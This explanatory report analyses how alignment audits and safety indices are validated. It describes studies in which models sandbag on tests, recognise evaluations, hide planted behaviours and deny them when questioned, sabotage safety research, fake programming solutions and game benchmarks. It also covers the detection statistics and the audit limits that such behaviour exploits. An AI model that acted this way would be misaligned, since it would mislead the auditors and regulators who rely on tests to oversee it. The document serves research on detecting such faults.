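One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. For this purpose, UK AISI built a simulated workplace based on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. The model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. UK AISI reports that, in this setting, models were substantially less likely than in Petri itself to consider that they were being tested.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used the simulated workplace to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. None of the models could reliably distinguish transcripts of the simulation from records of real deployment. But the four included Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 suggests that test makers have not kept up with newer models.

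Another remedy is to base tests on real use. The replays of the July incident did this by using summaries from an actual run. Models questioned whether their tool results were genuine less often in the replays than in the 100 scenarios written for testing, and Mythos 5 did so in only 9% of replays. GPT-6 Astra was again the exception, and suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. OpenAI applies a similar method to internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and simulates deployment to forecast misbehaviour.

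Tests built from real use seldom give a model the opportunity to do something very harmful, because such opportunities are rare in real use. If one arises once in 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 4,000 sessions has a 67% chance of containing none. An auditor who wants to test for grave misconduct will usually have to create the opportunity, and its unusualness may lead the model to recognise the test.

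### Detecting sandbagging from response patterns

Auditors can also look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately behaving differently on a test to give a false impression. The word usually refers to hiding an ability, but a model can also sandbag a safety test by being more cautious than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging from the pattern of passes and failures.

Their method uses the pass probabilities from item response theory. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. It then has an 81% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1% chance of passing only the hard one, although both patterns give a score of one out of two. Across a whole benchmark, a model that passes many hard items and fails many easy ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

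The researchers made models sandbag on 196 HarmBench items by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In selective runs, the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers flagged any run whose pattern was less probable than a cut-off, which also flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. This method caught 80% to 100% of the selective runs, depending on the wording and type of instruction, and needed no record of how the model normally behaves.

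With a false-positive rate of 10%, a flag is a reason to re-examine a model but doesn't prove that it sandbagged selectively. If 50 of 1,000 models did so and the method caught 90% of them, it would correctly flag 45 models and wrongly flag 95 others.

The method did much worse when models were extra cautious on every item, catching only 35% of those runs. Such a model's answers are consistent and resemble those of a model that really is more cautious. The researchers caught 84% of these cases by comparing the model's estimated ability on 40 items with its earlier record. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds of sandbagging.

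That second check needs an earlier record of the model's ordinary behaviour, which a new model doesn't have. A record from earlier tests may not help either, because if the model recognised those tests too, its behaviour won't appear to have changed. This limit is serious when a model suspects a test in nearly every session. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied only models they had instructed to sandbag, and they say their experiments don't show whether the method would catch a model trained to evade it.

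## Testing an index on models with known faults

An auditor can measure how often a test is wrong only if she already knows the right answer for some models. Researchers create such models by giving an ordinary model a particular fault, and then check whether someone who doesn't know about the fault can find it.

Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the audit flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that it passes. An audit needs both, because one that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. In the formula for judge errors, H was the judge's sensitivity on single answers and 1 − F was its specificity.

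Agreement between two judges cannot replace testing on models with known faults, because both judges may make the same mistake, such as trusting an apologetic tone. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If one judge rates every failure two steps milder than the other, their scores will correlate perfectly, but the milder judge may never report a critical failure.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it blind. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Because a test on one model can't establish how often audits succeed in general, they built 56 test models.

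### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

The 14 behaviours range from flattering every user to quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained some copies on conversations that display the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. Many copies then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to keep it secret. One method used only examples of discreet answers, while a stricter one also penalised admissions. Combining each planting method with each secrecy method gives four models per behaviour.

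An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and ended with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. They made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
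| Batches of messages that the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Answers after a push on the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each had a helper model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

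Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder silencing, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter one. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An auditor who had tried the best tool only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated it.

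Some tools turned up evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, one tool pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them, but its successes on a behaviour about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The agent questioned the model only about a third as often when it had the summaries.

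These success rates are useful for comparing tools, but an auditor can't use them to decide how far to trust a verdict. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't measure specificity. The agent also gets ten guesses, so one that knew the list of behaviours could score 71% by naming the same ten every time, without asking a question. The results also include the 12 models, out of 56, that the researchers had used to develop the tools.

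### Safe models and copies without refusals

*When No Benchmark Exists* introduces SimpleAudit, a tool whose score could serve as an index. An auditor model talks to the tested model for several turns, and a judge rates each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The average is then rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The known fault is a lack of refusals. The researchers compared three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, with copies whose refusals had been removed. Each pair is otherwise closely matched, so a gap in score should come from the missing refusals.

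The researchers ran each model ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios and calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random run of the safe model scores higher than a random run of its altered copy. Chance alone would give 0.5. With the two larger local judges and auditors, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00.

This is evidence that the score responds to safety, though only to one fairly obvious kind. An index that just counted refusals would pass the same test without measuring flattery or sabotage.

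The researchers also checked whether the scores depended mainly on the tested model. For each factor they report

partial η² = S_factor / (S_factor + S_residual)

S_factor is the variation in scores associated with that factor, and S_residual is the variation that no factor explains. The result was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures add up to more than 1 because they aren't shares of one total. Converted into shares, they are roughly 38% for the model, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained.

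Among the safe models alone, the same conversion gives about 50% for the model and 41% for the auditor and judge together. Buyers mostly choose among safe models, so they can't compare scores from different auditor-judge pairs.

Scores also vary from run to run. For safe models, a single run's score differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. The researchers conclude that ten runs are enough, but the 0.9 figure had to be small because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and a ninth of 8.3 is about 0.9. By similar arithmetic, a ten-run average will typically be about 2.8 points from the average of a very large number of runs. These figures are for single scenarios, so a score averaged over many scenarios should vary less.

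The choice of judge matters most for severe failures. Among the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as low or passed them. The two larger local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged the same conversations again. A judge that misses nearly half of the worst cases is useless for approving models, even if it ranks them correctly. However, GPT-5 is only another judge, so these percentages measure disagreement with its ratings, not necessarily error.

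A stronger auditor can make the comparison worse. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, switching from a 35-billion-parameter auditor to a 122-billion-parameter one lowered the AUROC for the smallest models from 0.97 to 0.89, because the stronger auditor made even the safe ones fail. With GPT-5 as auditor, the differences between safe models nearly disappeared. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" in Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*.

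### A choice between two models in Norway

The researchers then used SimpleAudit to compare two models that a Norwegian public agency might have to choose between, the Norwegian model Borealis and Google's Gemma 3. They tested both on 36 scenarios. The table shows the results for the 27-billion-parameter versions, as Borealis minus Gemma in percentage points.

| Scenarios | Average score | Share of critical failures |
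|---|---|---|
| Health care | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Norwegian language | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis looks like the better choice for a clinic or a benefits office. For language tasks, it has the higher average score but also more critical failures, so the choice depends on which matters more to the agency. The overall lead of 6 points is also uncertain, because the runs varied enough to give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points.

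Both models scored low, with Borealis at 43.7 out of 100 and Gemma at 37.6. *When No Benchmark Exists* therefore presents the comparison as material for experts, not as clearance to use either model.

English results would have been a poor guide to Norwegian ones. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 27B averaged 44 on Norwegian scenarios and 22 on English ones, while Qwen3.5-27B averaged 60 and 84. Gemma trailed by 62 points in English but only 16 in Norwegian. The two sets of scenarios differed in content as well as language, and the judge was a Qwen model, so language may not fully explain the difference.

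### When the average hides a saboteur

An average score can hide a fault that is obvious in individual sessions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two versions without this training. Bowman, who also works on Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to tell them apart using an automated audit of about 2,100 sessions, and he identified all five correctly.

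On its own, the automated audit singled out only one saboteur. The other two had average scores much like those of the sound versions, although the ratings of individual sessions almost always flagged their sabotage. If sabotage raises the rating from 2 to 10 in 20 of 2,100 sessions, the average rises by less than 0.08, which ordinary variation in the other sessions can easily hide. Bowman found the evidence by reading the sessions with the highest ratings.

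The result also depended on the comparison group. All three saboteurs would have stood out next to the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less, but so would both sound versions. The saboteurs were also an easy test, since Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide.

Many of the incriminating sessions had high ratings for bizarre behaviour, a dimension that did little to separate safe from unsafe models in *When No Benchmark Exists*. An index maker who had tested only on missing refusals might have dropped that dimension, even though it helped to catch the sabotaging models. The result of a known-fault test is evidence about that fault, and perhaps about closely related ones.

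### False alarms among a thousand models

Auditors can have trouble recognizing a sound model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their abilities. The people who built the models could also add harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. In the first round, the auditors flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

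False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are faulty, and that an audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Of the 114 flagged models, only 16 are faulty, which is 14%. In general, if p is the share of all models that are faulty,

share of flagged models that are faulty = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

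The audit is still worth running, because only about 0.5% of the models that pass are faulty, compared with 2% of all the models audited. But a regulator who banned every flagged model would ban six sound models for each faulty one.

With faults this rare, giving up some sensitivity for better specificity can be worthwhile. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. At those rates, the audit would catch about 11 of the 20 faulty models and miss nine instead of four. It would also raise about 10 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be right.

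Human auditors don't necessarily do better. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) estimates from its auditors' error rates that if 1% of cases involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the cases they flagged would actually involve it.

Most known-fault tests include too few models to establish an index's sensitivity or specificity. At 95% confidence, an index that catches three saboteurs out of three could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%, and one that passes two sound models out of two could have a specificity as low as 22%. To show a specificity above 90%, an auditor would have to test at least 29 sound models without a false alarm.

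### What a thousand clean trials allow

The same problem of small numbers arises within a single model when the failure is rare. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance that it never fails in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. In 10 million similar conversations, that would be about 30,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

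This bound assumes that the judge notices every failure. If it missed 44% of them, as the smallest SimpleAudit judge did with severe cases, then finding no failures in 1,000 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.53%, or 53,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions but only about 2,100 scenarios. If some failure never occurred, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07% if the sessions were independent, but 0.14% if sessions of the same scenario always ended the same way. Both figures would apply to Anthropic's mix of scenarios, not to ordinary use.

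### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main doubt about all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on narrow material. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves traces in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text.

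In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. On average, a tool that describes a model's activations in words led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in other models that had learned the quirk by imitating them.

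The quirk was also usually among the hardest to find when the researchers worked it into part of a model's original training data, which is closer to how a fault would arise by accident. Other attempts at realism had less consistent effects. Mixing in unrelated training data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and no different in four.

These results concern tools that read activations, so they apply most directly to an index such as AQI. An index that scores answers depends on how often the fault appears in them, and Szablewski and colleagues deliberately kept that frequency about the same. The agent in AuditBench worked mostly from answers, and its success also varied with the planting method. But AuditBench didn't match the strength of the behaviour across models, so some models may have shown it more often.

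Planted faults aren't always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 published models with known faults and found that planting the faults had damaged the models' general ability to chat. When they retrained these models by a gentler method, one tool for reading activations improved most on those that recovered the most ability, apparently because the damage had obscured the fault. Among their own medical models, those with a planted racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with a planted gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their ability to chat.

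Taylor and colleagues give another reason a planted fault may be harder to find than an accidental one. A model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it in words, so an auditor can't catch it by reading its reasoning.

So no single method of planting faults can substitute for ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models built by many methods, with faults of matched strength. An index maker could also use faults that developers have found in their own released models, such as the password guessing that Anthropic discovered in all its production models. The index maker would calculate the index as it stood before the discovery and check whether it showed any sign of the fault. These faults may be easier to detect than average, since someone has already found them.

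## What evidence each use in an audit requires

An auditor can measure how often an index misses faults by testing it on models whose faults are already known. The acceptable miss rate depends on how she will use the score. A company that uses an index to decide which of 50 models to examine first can tolerate many misses, but a regulator who uses it to certify a model as safe can't.

### The argument from a score to a claim

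In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim based on a test score needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper gives the example of an AI system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can solve textbook linear algebra questions, because the two use similar techniques, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

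The same reasoning applies to an alignment index. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the fraud prompts in a test. The narrowest claim an auditor could make is that the model refuses requests for help with fraud. To support that claim, the auditor has to show that the prompts cover the main types of fraud (content validity) and that the result holds in other wordings and settings (external validity).

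If the auditor claims that real customers will rarely get help with fraud, she is predicting a different quantity, so she should also check whether models with better test scores have had fewer confirmed cases of fraud in use (criterion validity). If she claims that the model is aligned, she is describing a property that nobody can observe directly, so she needs construct validity, meaning that the score should agree with other tests of alignment and should not simply reflect something else, such as general capability.

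Salaudeen and colleagues think an imperfect test can still be useful. If a score reliably predicts an outcome, people can use the prediction even when they disagree about what the score measures. This supports the more modest uses of an index, but a prediction that nobody can explain may fail without warning once developers start to train on the score.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels in turning a vague idea into a number: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments (such as rubrics, classifiers and formulas) and the resulting measurements. In their example, the broad concept is text that demeans social groups. The definition names particular groups and linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and makes the measurement the total number of occurrences. Annotators then count these using written guidelines. People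 can challenge the definition without knowing anything about software. A colleague might object that it omits slurs, and people with disabilities might want to add another pattern, calling them "inspirational".

The weights in a composite index belong in the definition of alignment, because they reflect a judgment about questions such as whether one answer that helps a fraudster is worse than ten needless refusals. Engineers have no special authority on such questions. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to instruments without first defining the concept precisely, which makes these choices hard for others to see or challenge. They also say that users must recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

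Published benchmarks seldom come with a full argument of this kind. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended phenomenon. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

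### Five uses of the same number

| Use | Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging models for closer study | Faults are more common among models with bad scores | The index flags a larger share of faulty models than of sound ones | Faulty models score as well as sound ones |
| Tracking one model over time | The measured behaviour has changed | The same items, scorer and settings each time, and a change larger than the noise | A new judge, new test conditions or training on the score explains the change |
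| Ranking models | Model A is safer than model B for a stated use | Judge error rates for each model, and the same order with other reasonable prompts, judges and weights | An equally reasonable choice reverses the order |
| Approving release | The model is safe enough for a stated use | A pass mark based on the cost of mistakes, a minimum for each serious harm, and items that resemble the intended use | The model fails a minimum, the use changes, or models with serious known faults also pass |
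| Certifying low risk | Severe misbehaviour is unlikely, including kinds that nobody has tested for | Everything needed for approval, plus separate evidence about abilities, safeguards and training | A dangerous model could plausibly have earned the same score |

Flagging needs the least evidence because a person examines each flagged model before anyone acts on the result. Its weakness is that faulty models the index passes go unnoticed unless someone examines those too. An auditor can check a random sample of the passed models, and if she finds no fault in 60, probably fewer than 5% of all the passed models are faulty.

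When an index is used to track a model over time, a small change in score is weak evidence that the model has changed. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8, so a change of less than 5.5 points could easily be noise. It is also hard to keep the test constant. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the same product name can refer to different model weights, system prompts, filters and tools over time. When an auditor has to replace a judge model, she can have the old and new judges score the same saved answers so that she doesn't mistake a stricter judge for a worse model.

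Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure, such as the same prompts and the same judge, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. When an audit ranks models, the same judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. An auditor who compares a Norwegian chatbot with an English one may also need different prompts to measure the same thing.

Approval needs a pass mark, which should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that approving a faulty model costs k times as much as holding back a sound one. Approval then makes sense only if

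chance that the model is faulty < 1 / (1 + k)

In the earlier example of 1,000 audited models, about 0.5% of those that passed were faulty. A pass would therefore be good enough for k = 50, where the limit is about 2%, but not for k = 1,000, where the limit is about 0.1%.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that the same claim and evidence can justify a "go" in one context and a "no-go" in another. They would accept lighter evidence for a puzzle game than for medical triage, where they want strict conditions and independent replication. They recommend that the people involved set the maximum acceptable risk before looking at the evidence, then record where the evidence is weak and publish the decision with its reasons.

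### METR's judgement on a claim of low risk

Certification is the hardest use because it covers behaviour that nobody has seen. For example, Anthropic claims in its August 2026 risk report that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It bases this claim on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Automated audit scores are part of the alignment assessment, so even a perfect score would supply only part of the case.

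Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

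Their doubt about detection matters a great deal, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a severe hidden fault. After a clean audit,

chance of a fault = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

Suppose the chance of a fault before the audit, p, is 10% and the specificity is 95%. If the audit would catch 95% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 0.6%. If it would catch half of them, the chance falls only to 5.5%, and if it would catch a tenth, to 9.5%. A clean result from a second audit that also catches half, with independent errors, would lower the 5.5% to 3.0%. If the second audit made the same errors as the first, its result wouldn't lower the chance at all. Anthropic's four arguments therefore strengthen each other only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons.

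A verdict that rests on limited capabilities also holds only while those capabilities stay limited. If the next model gets the same audit score but can do much more damage, the score gives METR no reason to repeat its conclusion. Something similar is already visible in the same risk report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

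In Anthropic's defence, perhaps no developer could confidently rule out misalignment today. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. METR's standard is therefore hard to meet, but a certificate of low risk that doesn't meet it would still mislead readers.

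### Safeguards against tuning

Outsiders could resolve Cotra's second doubt more easily if companies used verifiable safeguards against tuning models to their tests. The usual safeguards all help, but each has a drawback.

Private items prevent developers from training on the test. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, at first for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*. But outsiders can't check hidden items for mistakes, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for more openness. An index maker can partly address both concerns by retiring some items each year and publishing them with every model's answers.

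The replacements may be easier or harder than the old items, so the index maker should run both sets on a few unchanged models. If those models pass 92% of the old items and 88% of the new ones, the 4-point drop comes from the items.

Separating the people who tune a model from the people who audit it removes a conflict of interest. But outside auditors often have poorer access, and the developer may keep some control, as Anthropic did with its right to veto METR's October review. AI tools complicate the separation further. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the author built the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. The conclusions held when the author left that model out, and other auditors could easily run the same check.

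The same study shows why an auditor should publish a fixed protocol before seeing any scores. Three of its five predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong, and nobody could quietly drop them because they had been published in advance. The study also found an effect of question format that wasn't in the original plan, and confirmed it in a second experiment with its own published plan. Auditors should handle unexpected findings the same way, although this requires another experiment.

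A list of every variant tested helps readers allow for luck, but outsiders can't easily verify it, and developers have to decide what counts as a variant. Twenty nearly identical versions that answer the same items offer fewer chances for a lucky score than twenty very different ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations about evaluation from 52 studies and found agreement that reporting is weak. No developer will follow all 730, so an index maker might do better to insist on a few, including reporting the number of variants tested.

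Publishing component scores beside the total reveals losses that the total hides, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a sound model has an independent 5% chance of failing each of 12 components, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

A developer can follow all these safeguards and still be wrong about why a score improved. *Acceptance Cards* (2026) proposes four checks for methods meant to keep models safe during further training. The improvement must be statistically reliable, hold on fresh prompts, come from the claimed mechanism and transfer to other tasks. SafeLoRA, one such method, did not pass the full set.

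### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that readers have to weigh the components anyway, and a published formula lets critics see and dispute the weights. If only separate scores are published, a seller can advertise whichever looks best. Bean and colleagues generally advise measuring the parts of a phenomenon separately, but they accept combining several measures of the same concept when no one measure is adequate.

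Ulurmak and Kurban argue for separate scores, using an exercise in which they scored ten models from public evidence. The scores cover capability, resistance to jailbreaks in one attempt and in 100 attempts, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability. Their composite safety score is the average of all of these except capability. The table shows the five models with the highest composites, calculated from the published scores, where 1 is the best possible.

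| Model | Composite | Four behaviour scores | Two disclosure scores | Resistance over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.835 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 | 0.610 | 0.665 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.547 | 0.655 | 0.330 | 0.48 |

The two models at the bottom of this table have the best scores for resisting 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Mistral Large 3 by 0.23 on the composite, but about three quarters of that gap comes from transparency and auditability. Those two scores describe how openly a developer reports, which matters to a regulator but doesn't make a model better at resisting a persistent attacker.

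The composite also doesn't show how reliable its inputs are. Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 scores as estimates, but in their separate table of sources they classify 27 as estimated, including eight of the ten figures for 100 attempts. The evidence also comes from different test protocols, so they warn against treating the results as a ranking. They recommend keeping separate records of how the model behaved, where each figure came from, and who did the evaluation with what access.

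When an audit decides whether to approve a model, the stronger case is for setting separate minimum safety standards for serious harms. The auditor can then use a composite score to compare the models that meet all of them. Buyers still get one number for the remaining trade-offs, but a model that helps with a serious attack can't make up for it by rarely refusing harmless requests.

Some questions don't need an absolute score. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, look for behaviour peculiar to one company's model, such as censorship of topics that are sensitive for its owner. They put the same questions to a target model and several baseline models from other companies. A judge model rates each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored, and for each question they calculate

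deviation = target's rating − median rating of the baseline models

The target's score is the median deviation over all questions. In one case study, eight systems answered 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. The systems included DeepSeek-R1 both on DeepSeek's website and on another company's servers, which can help separate the model's behaviour from restrictions its host adds.

This method avoids defining a correct political answer, but a fault that all the models share produces no deviation. The score is also a median, so a model that censored 40 of the 100 questions and answered the other 60 like its peers would score zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's other measure, which averages how far the answers differ in meaning, should still rise. Even a comparative audit therefore needs results for individual topics.

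The Safety Washing Index, designed to expose exaggerated safety claims, is itself a composite. *Safety Washing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes it as an audit rubric with several criteria, based on five mechanisms that lead tests to overestimate safety. Its abstract offers published results as evidence for each mechanism. That evidence makes the criteria plausible but doesn't validate the combined score, because all five mechanisms could be real even if the index couldn't be used to determine which of two models had the more exaggerated record.

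To meet its own standard, the index would need weights fixed in advance and a test on models already known to behave worse in use than their benchmark scores suggest. On the evidence in the abstract, auditors can use it as a checklist but shouldn't rely on it as a measurement.

### What official guidance requires

Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that this classification can bring many more obligations. They warn that the classification could become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

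Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A signatory who relied on a composite index for these evaluations would therefore need evidence that the index's scores hold outside the test.

US guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) requested comments on draft practices to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations, and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a companion NIST report on statistical models, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how to quantify uncertainty, separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate item difficulty. These methods help with reliability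 but can't show that the items measure the right property.

Another NIST draft, from August 2026, is closer to Wallach and colleagues' approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations around the concepts they want to measure. An agency that followed it would have to think about its own needs first, but its results might be hard to compare with anyone else's.

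International guidance covers the final step, from score to decision, less fully. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document that excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming and refusal testing (NAAIMES, 2026). A developer could follow every practice in it and still have no evidence that a score of 90 is high enough to release a model.
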